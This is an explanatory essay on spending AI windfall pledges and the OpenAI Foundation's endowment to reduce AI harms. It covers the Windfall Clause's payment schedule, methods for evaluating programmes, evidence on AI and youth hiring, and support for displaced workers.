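# Spending AI windfall donations to reduce the harms of AI: the options and how to evaluate them

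## Windfall pledges, the money so far and the basics of evaluation

A windfall pledge is a promise by an artificial intelligence (AI) company or its owners to give away part of any extreme gains that AI brings them. Such pledges respond to the worry that AI systems may one day do most of the work people are now paid for, shifting income from wages to the shareholders of a few companies. Economists disagree about how likely this is. A pledge made beforehand would share some of that income with everyone else. Ideas for spending the money include help for workers who lose their jobs, cash or company shares for the whole population, research on making AI systems safe, and goods that get too little funding from markets, such as early warning of epidemics.

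The Windfall Clause, the best-known design for such a promise, has no known signatory. But the OpenAI Foundation, a charity with a related mission, held about $167 billion on paper at the end of 2025 because it owns roughly a quarter of the company that makes ChatGPT. Whether either kind of money reduces the harms of AI depends on what it buys, and finding out takes some basic evaluation tools.

### How the Windfall Clause works

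The Windfall Clause is a contract that six researchers at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute designed for AI companies. A company that signs it (a signatory) makes a legally binding promise to donate a rising share of its profits if they ever become extreme. The other party, the distributor, receives the money and then spends it or passes it on. In *The Windfall Clause*, O’Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) set the threshold for a windfall at profits before income tax of roughly 1% of gross world product, the value of everything the world economy produces in a year. They found no company in history that had earned so much, and they considered it unlikely but not implausible that one would.

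The pledge was designed for companies to sign before any of them had a serious chance of a windfall, while the promise still looked cheap and nobody knew who would end up rich and who would be resentful.

The purpose of the money depends on what "donate" means. *The Windfall Clause*, an earlier short paper (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019), defined it roughly as use that benefits humanity broadly, "with particular attention towards mitigating any downsides from deployment of windfall-generating AI". These two goals can conflict. A distributor that spent everything on malaria would benefit humanity but do nothing about the harms of AI. The longer report lists the greatest good per dollar and the smallest harm from AI as different aims a distributor might pursue, and leaves the choice open.

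### What a company would owe

O'Keefe and colleagues drew up one schedule of payments as a proof of concept, not a firm proposal. It works like an income tax with brackets. Each rate applies only to the profit within its band, and the bands depend on the size of the world economy. Their worked example is a company that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when the OECD projects world output of $268 trillion. Both figures are in 2010 dollars.

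| Slice of profit, as a share of world output | Rate | Profit in that slice in the 2060 example | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | $268 billion | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $2,412 billion | $24.12 billion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $2,320 billion | $464 billion |
| Above 10% | 50% | none | $0 |
| Total | | $5,000 billion | $488.12 billion |

The company would give just under 10% of its profit. The $5 trillion figure is for ease of illustration, with no claim that it is likely.

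Each rate applies only to the profits within its bracket, so the total owed rises without sudden jumps. A company with profits at exactly 1% of world output would owe 0.9% of those profits, a company at 2% would owe about 10%, and a company at 10% would owe about 18%. A company always keeps part of each additional dollar it earns, so the pledge gives it no reason to hold its profits down. The 1% rate below the windfall threshold raises little money, but the small early payments are meant to give the distributor practice while the stakes are low and to make it harder for the company to argue later that it never meant the contract to be binding.

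The payment depends heavily on the size of the world economy, and the OECD projection does not account for advanced AI. If AI doubled world output to $536 trillion, the same $5 trillion profit would fall below the 1% threshold, and the payment would drop from $488 billion to about $45 billion. This is roughly the intended effect, since the clause was meant to respond to a company's size relative to the world economy. But the payment also depends on how many companies share the profit. Ten companies that each earned 0.5% of world output would together owe about a twentieth of what a single company with the same combined profit would owe. A boom could therefore put millions of people out of work and still leave very little in the fund, if the profits were spread over ten companies.

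In 2018 Apple, then the most profitable technology company, earned about 0.06% of world output and would have owed nothing under this schedule. Only the Saudi state oil company Aramco earned enough to reach the 1% rate. Technology profits have grown a great deal since. If world output is about $120 trillion a year and a company earns $200 billion before tax, on the order of what Alphabet or Nvidia earns today, it would owe nothing on the first $120 billion and 1% of the remaining $80 billion. That is $800 million, or 0.4% of its profit. The 20% rate would begin only at a profit of $1.2 trillion a year, six times what this company earns.

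### Why a company might sign, and why none has

O'Keefe and colleagues thought that signing a windfall pledge could benefit a company enough to justify the cost. Signing might win goodwill among customers, attract researchers who care how others use their work, and make governments less inclined to tax the company heavily or seize its assets. The company would have to pay only if it grew richer than any company before it.

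The short paper estimates that cost for a company that in 2019 has a 1% chance of reaching the profits of the 2060 example and would then owe $488 billion every year for ever. With future payments discounted at 10% a year, the expected cost is about $649 million in 2010 dollars. That is about 60% more than the $414 million given in 2015 by the drug company Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate donor of cash that year. The estimate is reliable only to an order of magnitude, because the textbook formula for a perpetual payment that starts in 2060 gives about $1.1 billion on the same assumptions. The expected cost is also proportional to the odds. A company that puts its chances at 10% faces ten times the cost, so the companies most likely to earn a windfall have the most to lose by signing. The paper acknowledges this problem and suggests that such companies might commit to smaller payments.

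The legal case for the clause depends on the same reasoning. Directors of an American company must act in its interest, and courts in Delaware, where a large share of big American companies are incorporated, accept charitable gifts only if they are reasonable. Those courts use the tax code's limit on deductions, 10% of a company's taxable income, as a guide. If the clause took effect, the donations could exceed that limit. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost at signing, as it would judge a grant of share options that later turned out to be worth billions. They concede that courts are more likely than usual to depart from precedent when a contract is this novel.

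No AI company appears to have signed a Windfall Clause, though OpenAI once had a related arrangement. When it added a business to its nonprofit in 2019, it capped its first investors' returns at one hundred times their stake, and profit above the cap was to go to the nonprofit. It gave up that structure when it reorganised in October 2025.

### The money so far

The reorganisation turned OpenAI's business into a public benefit corporation, a company that can pay its shareholders but also has a stated public purpose. The nonprofit took the name OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the company and received a 26% stake, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). In *Built to benefit everyone* (2025), the Foundation's chair, Bret Taylor, valued the stake at about $130 billion and said the Foundation would receive more shares if the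 company's value passed a certain milestone.

A later tax filing put the figure higher, at $167 billion. On 31 December 2025 the Foundation held about $140.2 billion in shares and $26.8 billion in rights to more shares, according to the New York Times report in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). That makes it the largest charity in the United States by estimated assets. It began 2025 with about $14 million.

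The nonprofit granted $7.6 million in 2024 and about $41 million in 2025. The 2025 total was about 0.025% of its year-end assets, though the comparison is a little unfair because the Foundation had held its shares for only two months by then. Nearly all of the 2025 money came from the People-First AI Fund, which awarded $40.5 million to 208 American community organisations that December.

The promises are far larger. In October 2025 the Foundation committed $25 billion to curing diseases and to AI resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harms from AI. It gave no time frame (WTOP News, *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants*, 2026). In March 2026 Taylor's *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* announced that the Foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion over the following year. That sum includes early spending towards the $25 billion, so adding the two counts some of the money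 twice.

By June 2026 much of the new money had not yet reached recipients. Inside Philanthropy's *12 People to Know at the OpenAI Foundation* (2026) listed $100 million that the Foundation had announced for life sciences, more than $130 million for AI resilience that it was still finalising, and an initial $250 million for work on the economic effects of AI. The smaller community fund paid out a further $9.5 million from its first round (OpenAI Foundation, *Update on the People-First AI Fund*), and on 1 October the Foundation named 163 recipients of another $50 million (OpenAI Foundation, *Supporting Communities*, 2026).

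The latest figures are the least reliable. TMTPost's news item of 4 December 2026, *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*, reported that the Foundation had approved $1 billion in grants over the previous eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars. The item attributes these figures to the tax filing, but a filing for a period ending in December 2025 cannot contain them, so they probably come from the Foundation itself. If they are right, the Foundation has approved enough grants to meet its one-year goal but has not yet paid out that much.

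At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, the pledges come from individuals. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that all the co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. He added that employees had pledged shares worth billions of dollars and that the company had committed to matching those gifts. A pledge to give away a percentage of one's wealth doesn't specify when the money will be given or to what cause, and until the shares are transferred to a charity, it depends on the giver keeping their word.

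### Gifts of shares compared with a claim on profits

A Windfall Clause requires little of a company until its profits are enormous. OpenAI is far from that point. It was on track to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027, according to a report by The Information, relayed by Reuters in CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026). Cash burn differs from an accounting loss, but a company in this position would owe nothing under the schedule. OpenAI's Foundation is already rich because it holds shares, and investors pay today for profits they expect later. This gives shares an advantage over a Windfall Clause for reducing harms, since people may lose their jobs, or criminals may misuse AI systems, long before any company's profits reach 1% of world output.

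The drawback is that the endowment's value depends on investors' expectations. Inside Philanthropy describes the endowment as a single stake that is hard to sell. To make large grants, the Foundation must find buyers for its shares, borrow against them or wait for dividends. OpenAI filed confidentially in June 2026 to list on the stock market, which would make selling easier. But if investors lose faith in the company, the endowment will shrink at once, even though workers who have already lost their jobs will be no better off.

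A large block of shares can also yield more than the clause. In the 2060 example, the signatory gives up just under 10% of its profit, while an owner of 26% of the same company has a claim on 26% of its after-tax profit. Ignoring tax and dilution from new shares, the clause yields more than the shares only when profits exceed about 13% of world output, a level that O'Keefe and colleagues found hard even to imagine. However, the clause sets a payment for each year, while the company can reinvest its profits for decades instead of paying them out to shareholders.

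It is easier for a company to dodge a promise to donate than to take back shares a charity already holds. O'Keefe and colleagues worried that a signatory might use loopholes or creative accounting to escape its pledge. In one of their variants, the company issues new stock to a nonprofit once its profits or market value pass a set level. The OpenAI Foundation's right to further shares at a valuation milestone is similar.

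A Windfall Clause would contractually require attention to the downsides of AI, but shares come with no such requirement. The Foundation has a wider mission, that artificial general intelligence (AI able to do most of what people can do) should benefit all of humanity. Research on Alzheimer's disease fits that mission, even though it doesn't repair any harm that AI has caused.

### How to tell whether spending works

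The total dollars granted and the number of organisations funded describe only the spending. To learn whether the spending reduced a harm, an evaluator has to compare what happened with what would have happened without it (the counterfactual).

Suppose a distributor pays $5 million for a retraining course, and 1,000 call-centre workers who lost their jobs to AI systems attend it. A year later, 600 of them have work. Many of the 600 would have found work without the course, because people who lose a job usually look for another. Dividing $5 million by 600 gives about $8,300, which therefore understates the cost of each job gained through the course.

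A randomised trial is the most reliable way to find out how many. Imagine that 2,000 people applied for the 1,000 places and the distributor drew lots. Because chance decided who got in, the two groups should be much alike in age, skill and determination, and the people who missed out can serve as the counterfactual. If 520 of those who missed out have work after a year, the course produced 80 extra jobs. Its cost-effectiveness, the amount of benefit per dollar, is one extra job for every $62,500, more than seven times the cost per job from the naive count. With groups of this size, chance could easily shift the result by four percentage points in either direction, so the course may have produced as few as 40 extra jobs or as many as 120.

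Trials of this kind can be cheap to arrange when a programme has more applicants than money. The OpenAI Foundation chose its first community grantees after an open call. A funder with too many applicants could pick the clearly strong applications on merit and draw lots among the borderline ones. The applicants who lost the draw would form a comparison group, and following them up would be the main added cost.

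If nobody held a lottery, evaluators may be able to use an accident of rules or timing instead, which researchers call a quasi-experiment. Suppose the course took everyone who lost a job on or after 1 July and nobody who lost one earlier. Workers dismissed in the last week of June probably resemble those dismissed in the first week of July, so comparing the two groups comes close to a trial. It needs the extra assumption that the date made no other difference. If the biggest employer in town dismissed its trainees in June and its managers in July, the evaluator would mistake the effect of experience for an effect of the course.

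Measuring employment after a year is slow and expensive, so funders often use a proxy, an easily counted substitute for the result they care about. For this course, the proxy might be certificates. If 900 people finish, each certificate costs about $5,600. That figure would be the same if the course had helped nobody find work, even though it looks excellent. A proxy is useful to the extent that someone has checked its link to the real result. A trial can check that link for retraining. Work meant to prevent a rare disaster, such as an epidemic started with the help of AI, may have no observable result for decades, so funders have to judge it by proxies such as the number of days it takes to detect a new disease.

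## Which harms count, and whether the money should target them

A distributor has to decide what counts as a harm of AI before it can measure whether its spending reduced any. The Windfall Clause covers "any downsides" of the AI that earned the money but doesn't list them. The reasons its designers gave for wanting a clause are a good starting point for a list.

### Sorting the harms

The most familiar harm is lost work. O'Keefe and colleagues worry more about people becoming unemployable, because AI systems outperform them at everything an employer would pay for, than about temporary unemployment. Retraining would not help much if new skills went out of date before workers finished learning them. The effect on wages depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily firms replace people with machines when machines get cheaper. Wages can rise as automation spreads if the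 elasticity is below 1, because people and machines then mostly complement each other. If it is above 1, firms switch to machines and workers' share of income shrinks.

The money workers lose in this way goes to owners, and a small part of the population owns most of the shares. Wealth could become even more concentrated if a handful of companies dominate the AI industry, which is plausible because a model is expensive to build but cheap to offer to one more customer. Great wealth can also buy political influence. The victims of that harm are hard to identify, because a company can gain too much influence over a government without anyone's pay falling right away.

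Poor countries have often grown richer by selling goods and services produced with low-wage labour. O'Keefe and colleagues quote research suggesting that this is becoming harder, because new technologies favour skilled work and global supply chains make it harder to offset a lack of technology with cheap labour. Workers in rich countries who lose their jobs may also stop buying what poor countries make. Many of the people harmed would be those who were never hired, because the factory or office that would have employed them never opened.

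Political instability would mostly follow from these other losses. Governments might rush through bad regulation, old agreements between countries might weaken, and people whose living standards had collapsed might support drastic responses. A programme that restores incomes might also reduce this instability, so an evaluator could easily count the same benefit twice.

Accidents and misuse belong on the list too, though O'Keefe and colleagues did not give them as motives for the clause. An AI system might cause unintended damage or help a criminal shut down a hospital's computers.

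### Preventing, softening and compensating

Donors can spend money to prevent, soften or compensate for any of these harms. Prevention makes a harm less likely, softening limits the damage once it has begun, and compensation gives victims something of value without undoing the damage. The table gives examples of each.

| Harm | Preventing it | Softening it | Compensating for it |
|---|---|---|---|
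| Lost jobs and wages | Developing AI tools that assist staff instead of replacing them | Help with finding new work | Payments to replace lost wages |
| Concentrated wealth and power | Spreading ownership of AI companies early | Funding independent journalism and oversight | Cash for everyone out of the profits |
| Lost development paths | Building export industries that AI threatens less | Support for regions whose exports shrink | Transfers to the affected countries |
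| Political instability | Keeping incomes steady through the transition | Mediation between hostile groups | Aid for people hurt in unrest |
| Accidents and misuse | Research on AI safety | Vaccines, backups and early detection | Payments to victims |

Compensation works well for lost wages but badly for almost all other harms. Money cannot make up for a death or restore a citizen's share of political power. A Windfall Clause pays out late, so it may miss the chance to prevent such harms.

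The options also differ in how much a funder needs to know about what caused a harm. A vaccine protects people whether a pathogen came from a laboratory, a bat or a criminal using an AI model, but a fund that compensates people for AI job losses has to establish who lost a job, how much it cost them, and whether AI was the reason.

### Whether AI is already taking jobs

Economists have spent the past year arguing over this question for workers in their early twenties. Their disagreement shows how hard attribution is, even with millions of records.

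*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses data from ADP, a payroll company, to follow a fixed set of American firms with a total of 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorts occupations into five groups by exposure, an estimate of how much of the work a language model could do or speed up. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. The paper's headline figure of 19% is larger than the actual fall because it compares the exposed occupations with the others. For every 100 young workers they had in November 2022, the exposed occupations had about 89 in June 2026, which is 19% fewer than the 110 they would have had if they had grown as fast as the others.

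Older workers showed no comparable gap, and total employment at these firms rose by about 6%. Firms hired fewer young people into exposed jobs rather than dismissing more of them. The losses clustered in occupations where people mostly use Anthropic's Claude to do a task for them, and did not show up in the same way where people mostly use it to help with a task. This last pattern is the paper's best evidence that AI has something to do with the gap, since it is hard to see why interest rates or the pandemic would produce it.

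Brynjolfsson and colleagues still do not claim that AI caused the gap, and their own checks give good reason for caution. Young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations had fallen 18 percentage points behind that in the least exposed fifth. Exposed occupations employ more graduates, however, and the figure halved to 9 points after adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation. It is unclear which figure to prefer. The smaller one is better if graduates are struggling because schools and universities taught them badly during the pandemic, but if they are struggling because AI systems are good at what universities teach, the adjustment removes part of the effect it is meant to isolate.

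The gap is also much smaller in national data. Between 2022 and 2024 it was about 13 points in the ADP records but only about 2 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero, in the American Community Survey, a large government household survey. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services and disagree mainly on education, health and public administration. Some of the young people missing from the payrolls of ADP's clients may be working elsewhere.

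Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, think remote work is a better explanation. They assembled 243 million records of new hires, mostly from résumés, and 407 million online job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. Their main outcome was the share of new hires who are junior, and they compared how it changed across occupations that differ in exposure to AI and in suitability for working from home. Taken alone, a large difference in either measure (two standard deviations) predicted a fall of around 5 percentage points in the junior share by 2025. But the same occupations tend to score high on both measures, with a rank correlation of 0.77. When they put both into one model, the effect of remote work remained, while the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

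They argue that juniors need supervision and learn by sitting near people who know more, so a firm whose staff work from home gets less out of hiring them. The timing supports this explanation. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* reports that the junior share began to fall in early 2022, several months before ChatGPT's release. Liberty Street Economics, a blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, also dates the rise in youth unemployment to before AI spread widely.

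Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried to reproduce the result on the ADP data and could not. When they accounted for remote work, their estimate fell only from 18 points to about 15. They also found the gap in exposed jobs that people can't do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist, where remote work is unlikely to be the cause. Some of the disagreement may arise because one team measures seniority by the worker's age and the other partly by the position. Exposed occupations boomed during the pandemic and then fell back, but by November 2022 they had returned to roughly their earlier position relative to other jobs. If the fall had only been the end of a boom, it should have stopped there, but it went on for more than three years.

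The third study looks at unemployment. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) used the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the official US unemployment rate. They focused on summer 2026 because new graduates look for work in summer, and 2026 might be the first year in which enough workplaces used AI for an effect to be visible. They found no spike in unemployment among recent graduates in June, July and August 2026 compared with earlier summers, and no significant rise relative to older graduates or young people without a degree. A broader rate, which also counts people who want a job but are not officially unemployed, was nearly two points higher but showed no significant increase either.

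These findings conflict less than they seem to. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer but works in a shop is missing from the payroll data's count of workers in the exposed occupation, but the survey counts them as employed. A household survey also includes few recent graduates in any one month, so it could miss a modest effect. It would probably not miss a collapse, so Fairlie and Wu's result is good evidence that none had happened by August 2026.

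Evidence from elsewhere is just as mixed. Rost and Stephany (2026), in *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, cite a study of 110 economies that found fewer advertisements for exposed occupations after ChatGPT, but no significantly steeper fall for junior posts than for senior ones. They also cite a German study that attributes the decline mainly to the recession. In their own experiment, managers at 1,435 German firms imagined needing extra capacity for either standardised or complex tasks, assigned at random. Those assigned complex tasks were less willing to use AI in place of a new junior employee, by about half a point on a five-point scale. The managers also expected AI to reduce their hiring over the next two years, more for juniors than for experienced staff. These are only intentions, and managers' forecasts about new technology may well be wrong, but they suggest that AI's effect on junior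 hiring will remain a concern.

The harm may extend beyond people looking for their first job. Ahn and Carollo (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation*, found that since language models arrived, job-finding and job-switching rates have fallen more for American workers with high exposure to AI and high adoption of it than for other workers. Layoff counts don't include the loss to workers who keep their jobs but can no longer leave for better ones.

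I think this evidence shows that AI has probably reduced hiring of young people in some exposed occupations, though nobody can yet say by how much, and that it has not caused mass unemployment. This makes compensation hard to target, because the people most likely to have lost out are applicants whom firms never hired. They have no dismissal letter to show, and even if a fund knew that AI accounted for half of the missing jobs, it could not tell which rejected applicants to pay.

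### Three hard cases

A downside here means a harm that developing or deploying highly capable AI causes or makes more likely. This definition is less clear when applied to particular people.

It can be hard to tell whether AI caused a harm, even when an agency lays off a translator and gives her work to a language model. Computers were translating text long before today's models, and the agency might have cut staff later anyway. Her claim may also depend on whose AI replaced her. The short version of the proposal refers to downsides from "windfall-generating AI", while the longer report refers to harms from advanced AI in general. If the agency used a free model from a company that earned no windfall, she has no claim under the narrower wording. I think the broader wording is better, because the translator can't choose which model replaces her, and a fund that had to identify the model behind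 every layoff would spend much of its money on investigators.

A call-centre worker in a poor country might lose her job because her employer's American client has automated its customer service and ended the contract. AI caused her loss about as clearly as it caused the translator's, and the definition doesn't depend on nationality, so she counts. In practice she is easy to overlook. The client's savings arise in a different country from her loss, so a tax on them is unlikely to compensate her. She may also be fairly well off by local standards, and a fund that reached only people like her would miss the shopkeeper who sold her lunch and the school-leavers who had hoped for jobs like hers.

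The clerk dismissed in a recession lost his job because his employer ran out of customers, but AI could still turn his temporary layoff into a permanent one. If sales recover after a year and the firm buys an AI system instead of rehiring him, his permanent job loss counts as a harm that AI "makes more likely". A fund could not know on the day of his dismissal whether this would happen. It would have to either wait to see who got rehired, and pay him late, or pay right away and include many people whom AI never affected.

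The clerk and the translator may live on the same street, pay the same rent and have the same poor prospects, so treating them differently would require a strong reason.

### The case for repairing the harms of AI

O'Keefe and colleagues leave the distributor to choose between a broad aim, doing the most good per dollar, and a narrow one, minimizing harm from AI. They point out that charitable opportunities vary widely in how much good they do, so a bad choice can forgo much of the benefit, and that people disagree about what "good" means.

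The argument for the narrow aim starts from the principle that, in fairness, people who gain by imposing losses on others owe them repair. AI deployment enriches some people and imposes losses on others. Pledged money comes out of those gains, so it is the natural means of repair. If this is right, the distributor should treat the money somewhat like a debt and pay the people who suffered the losses before looking for better causes.

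The principle is too broad. A baker who opens a better shop across the road from a rival takes customers from him, but few people think she owes him anything. Market economies depend on competition that causes such losses. A defender can reply that the rival can improve his bread or find other work, while a person whom machines outperform at everything can do neither. Economists often call a change an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead, whether or not they do, and a loser may reasonably ask why the winners shouldn't actually pay. I think these replies support only a weaker principle, that large and inescapable losses create a claim on large gains. They don't show that every worker who loses out to a machine has such a claim.

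The claim that AI deployment imposes losses faces the evidence problem above, and it also leaves open who is responsible for them. The developer built the system, but an employer chose to use it and customers benefited from lower prices. One reply to the evidence problem is that a Windfall Clause pays out substantial sums only if AI profits are enormous, and large losses of work would then be much more likely than they are today. This reply works well for the clause but less well for the OpenAI Foundation, whose shares are already very valuable while the losses are still disputed.

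It is also doubtful that a pledge is the right way to repair harm. Courts and taxes exist to make people pay for damage, and a voluntary gift by one company would partly repair harm done by rivals that gave nothing. But a company that signs a clause instructing the distributor to attend to AI's downsides has accepted that purpose, and the distributor should respect it. O'Keefe and colleagues list compensation for people who lose their jobs through no fault of their own among the intended uses. They add that people across the political spectrum are more willing to support aid for those who cannot work through no fault of their own, so a fund with this purpose might keep public support for longer.

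In the short paper, O'Keefe and colleagues mention another reason to share the money, which is that humanity at large will have borne the risk of the innovations that led to the windfall. This reason doesn't favor singling out identified victims. If bearing the risk gives people a claim to the money, everyone has one, including people who were not harmed.

### The case for helping the worst off

The opposing argument is that the cause of a harm shouldn't determine who gets help. Hunger hurts as much after a drought as after a layoff caused by AI. Because money is limited and a dollar does more for a poor person than for a rich one, the distributor should spend each dollar where it helps most, which will usually mean on people who are very poor.

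In a simple model, every doubling of income improves a person's life by the same amount, whether it takes them from $500 to $1,000 a year or from $30,000 to $60,000. The value of income is then logarithmic, so the value of an extra dollar is proportional to 1 divided by income. Under this assumption, an extra dollar is worth 60 times as much to someone living on $500 a year as to someone living on $30,000.

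The ratio is smaller for larger gifts, because the poorer person gets less poor as the money arrives. A gift of $1,000 triples an income of $500, a gain of 1.10 on the logarithmic scale. The same gift adds about 3% to an income of $30,000, a gain of 0.033, so the ratio is about 34.

If AI displaces a worker earning $30,000 and their next job pays half as much, a payment of $15,000 would make up the loss for a year by doubling their income. The same $15,000, split into gifts of $500, would double the incomes of thirty people living on $500 a year. Even if the distributor counted the worker's loss twice because AI caused it, the gifts to the poorer people would still count for 15 times as much. The distributor would have to give the worker's loss more than 30 times the weight to favor the worker, which is far more than "particular attention" would normally suggest.

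The result depends on the logarithm, which is an assumption about people's lives that nobody can verify exactly. If the value of a dollar fell with the square root of income, the 60 would become about 8, and if it fell with the square of income, the 60 would become 3,600. Low prices in poor countries don't change the logarithmic ratio as long as both incomes are in dollars at market exchange rates, because they raise the real value of the gift and of the recipient's existing income in the same proportion.

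A more serious objection is that income doesn't capture much of the harm of losing a job. The worker may also lose a house, a marriage or a sense of being useful, and suddenly dropping to an income of $15,000 is a different experience from earning that amount steadily. These are good reasons to count a job loss as worse than the lost income alone. But extreme poverty also does harm that income doesn't capture, including the deaths of young children, so it should be counted as worse too.

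The most practical objection is that if AI companies' money goes abroad while the people they displaced get nothing, resentment could grow and lead to the political instability that the clause was partly meant to avoid. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that people who keep their standard of living are less likely to support a destabilising response. Someone who wants the money to go to the worst off can accept this and count stability as a benefit. But nobody has a good estimate of how much stability a given payment buys, so the value assigned to it will be close to a guess.

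The two aims also overlap more than one would expect from the argument. If the call-centre worker's income drops from $4,000 to $1,000, a dollar is worth 30 times as much to her as to someone on $30,000, and her loss is a harm of AI under any sensible definition. Preventing a harm can also satisfy both aims when the harm would be large and prevention is cheap. The aims diverge most clearly over compensation in rich countries. I find repair a weak reason for a charity to spend money there, because the victims are hard to identify, governments can afford to help them, and the money does far more good elsewhere. If a distributor does work in a rich country, it would do better to help both the clerk and the translator according to need, and save the cost of finding out who lost a job to AI.

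### Cash as a yardstick

GiveWell, an American organisation that researches charities for donors, applies this kind of reasoning. It uses cash gifts to very poor households as a benchmark and rates other programmes as multiples of it. The logic is that a charity can nearly always give poor people money to spend as they see fit, so a more elaborate programme should have to do more good than that. O'Keefe and colleagues cite GiveWell to support the idea that windfall money could do more good if it were spent in other countries.

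The method needs a common unit, and GiveWell uses the value of doubling one person's consumption for a year. To compare programmes that save lives on the same scale, it makes an explicit judgement about how many doublings a life is worth. For a young child, it has used roughly a hundred.

For years GiveWell looked for programmes that it rated at about eight to ten times as good as giving people cash, using the main programme of the charity GiveDirectly as its benchmark. In November 2024 it raised its estimate of that programme's value to three to four times the previous figure, because newer evidence suggested that cash transfers also benefit recipients' neighbours and reduce deaths among young children. GiveWell kept the old estimate as its unit, so cash now scores 3 to 4 instead of 1, and a programme that scores 8 to 10 is only about two to three times as good as cash.

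The retraining course from the previous section shows how a distributor might use the yardstick. The course produced one extra job for every $62,500. Suppose each of those jobs doubles a worker's income for ten years, which is generous. The $62,500 then buys 10 doublings of a year's income. Given as cash to people living on $500 a year, the same sum would double 125 incomes for a year, before subtracting delivery costs or counting any gain to neighbours. The course could still be the best way to help displaced workers, but a distributor that chose it in order to target them would be giving up a much larger benefit, as measured by the yardstick.

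The yardstick leaves out who caused a loss and whether anyone owes repair, so it cannot settle the argument about fairness. It also captures little of the harm from concentrated power, because a programme that kept a government independent of an AI company might not raise anyone's consumption for many years.

Programmes to prevent rare disasters are hard to evaluate because funders can't run a trial to measure how much they reduce the risk. Suppose a $100 million programme reduces the risk of an engineered epidemic that would kill 10 million people. If it lowers the probability by one in a thousand, it saves 10,000 lives on average, at $10,000 each, which compares well with the best charities in the world. If it lowers the probability by only one in a million, it saves 10 lives on average, at $10 million each, which would be a waste of money.

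## Support for workers who lose their jobs

Economists who study the cost of losing a job usually look at mass layoffs, such as plant closures, which affect good and bad workers alike. A firm that dismisses only one person may have picked its weakest worker. *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 1993) followed people in Pennsylvania who lost their jobs in the mass layoffs of the early 1980s after at least six years with their employer. More than five years later, they still earned about 25% less than they would have otherwise.

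Davis and von Wachter (2011), in *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss*, added up the earnings that American men lost over the twenty years after a layoff, discounting later years. The men had spent at least three years at a larger firm. Their losses came to 1.4 years of previous earnings if national unemployment was below 6% at the time of the layoff, and 2.8 years if it was above 8%. For someone who had earned $50,000 a year, these losses equal $70,000 and $140,000.

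Most of the earnings loss comes from lower pay in later jobs. *Sources of Displaced Workers' Long-Term Earnings Losses* (Lachowska, Mas and Woodbury, 2020) uses records of hours and earnings for workers in Washington State who lost their jobs in the 2008 recession. Their hours largely recovered over the following years, but their hourly wages stayed low. More than half of the wage loss came from losing a good match between worker and employer, which is hard for any programme to recreate. An evaluator who checks only whether people are back at work will therefore miss most of the loss.

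Besides the financial damage, losing a job can shorten a worker's life. *Job Displacement and Mortality* (Sullivan and von Wachter, 2009) found that death rates among long-serving male workers in Pennsylvania rose by 50% to 100% in the year after a layoff and were still somewhat higher twenty years later. If the effect lasts, losing a job at 40 reduces a man's life expectancy by 1 to 1.5 years.

These figures describe established workers, but the best evidence of harm from AI so far concerns young people whom firms did not hire. The closest comparison is people who graduate into a recession. Oreopoulos, von Wachter and Heisz (2012) found that Canadian men who did so earned about 9% less at first, and that the gap took around ten years to close.

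### How each remedy is meant to work

The cheapest form of support is job-search help. A caseworker reviews a worker's CV, suggests vacancies and checks that the worker is applying for jobs. This can shorten unemployment when suitable jobs exist and the worker has trouble finding or getting them, but it doesn't teach the worker new skills.

General retraining programs usually give workers a voucher for a course at a local college. Workers give up months of possible earnings in the hope of better pay afterwards, so the new skill has to stay valuable long enough to repay the fees and the lost earnings. They also have to guess which skills employers will want.

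In sectoral training, the provider picks an industry with vacancies, such as health care or computer support, and asks employers there what skills they need. It then selects applicants who are likely to finish, trains them for a recognised certificate, and helps them find jobs.

Wage insurance pays workers who lose a job and take a lower-paid one part of the difference in wages. If someone who earned $45,000 takes a job at $35,000, a scheme that covers half the difference pays $5,000 a year. Because workers get the money only if they have a new job, it encourages them to accept lower-paid work sooner, before employers start to see a long spell of unemployment as a bad sign.

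Longer unemployment benefits give people time to hold out for a better job, but may also lead them to search less hard. Schmieder, von Wachter and Bender (2012) studied Germany, where workers became entitled to longer benefits at certain ages, and found that each extra month of entitlement lengthened the average spell without work by three or four days. In later work they found that the extra time did not lead to better pay. Longer benefits therefore help mostly by replacing income, which matters a great deal to a family with no savings, and they delay the return to work only modestly.

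### Caseworkers did better than vouchers

The largest American trial of job-search help and general retraining tested services funded by the federal Workforce Investment Act. *Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers* (Fortson, Rotz and colleagues, 2017) reports the results after 30 months. The trial randomly assigned about 35,000 jobseekers in 28 randomly chosen areas to three groups. The first could use only basic services, mainly job listings and other self-service tools. The second could also see a caseworker, and the third could use all the services, including money for training.

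Access to a caseworker raised earnings over 30 months by $3,300 to $7,100 (7% to 20%), depending on whether the researchers used government records or their own survey. The benefits exceeded the costs. Adding access to training money produced no detectable further gain in earnings.

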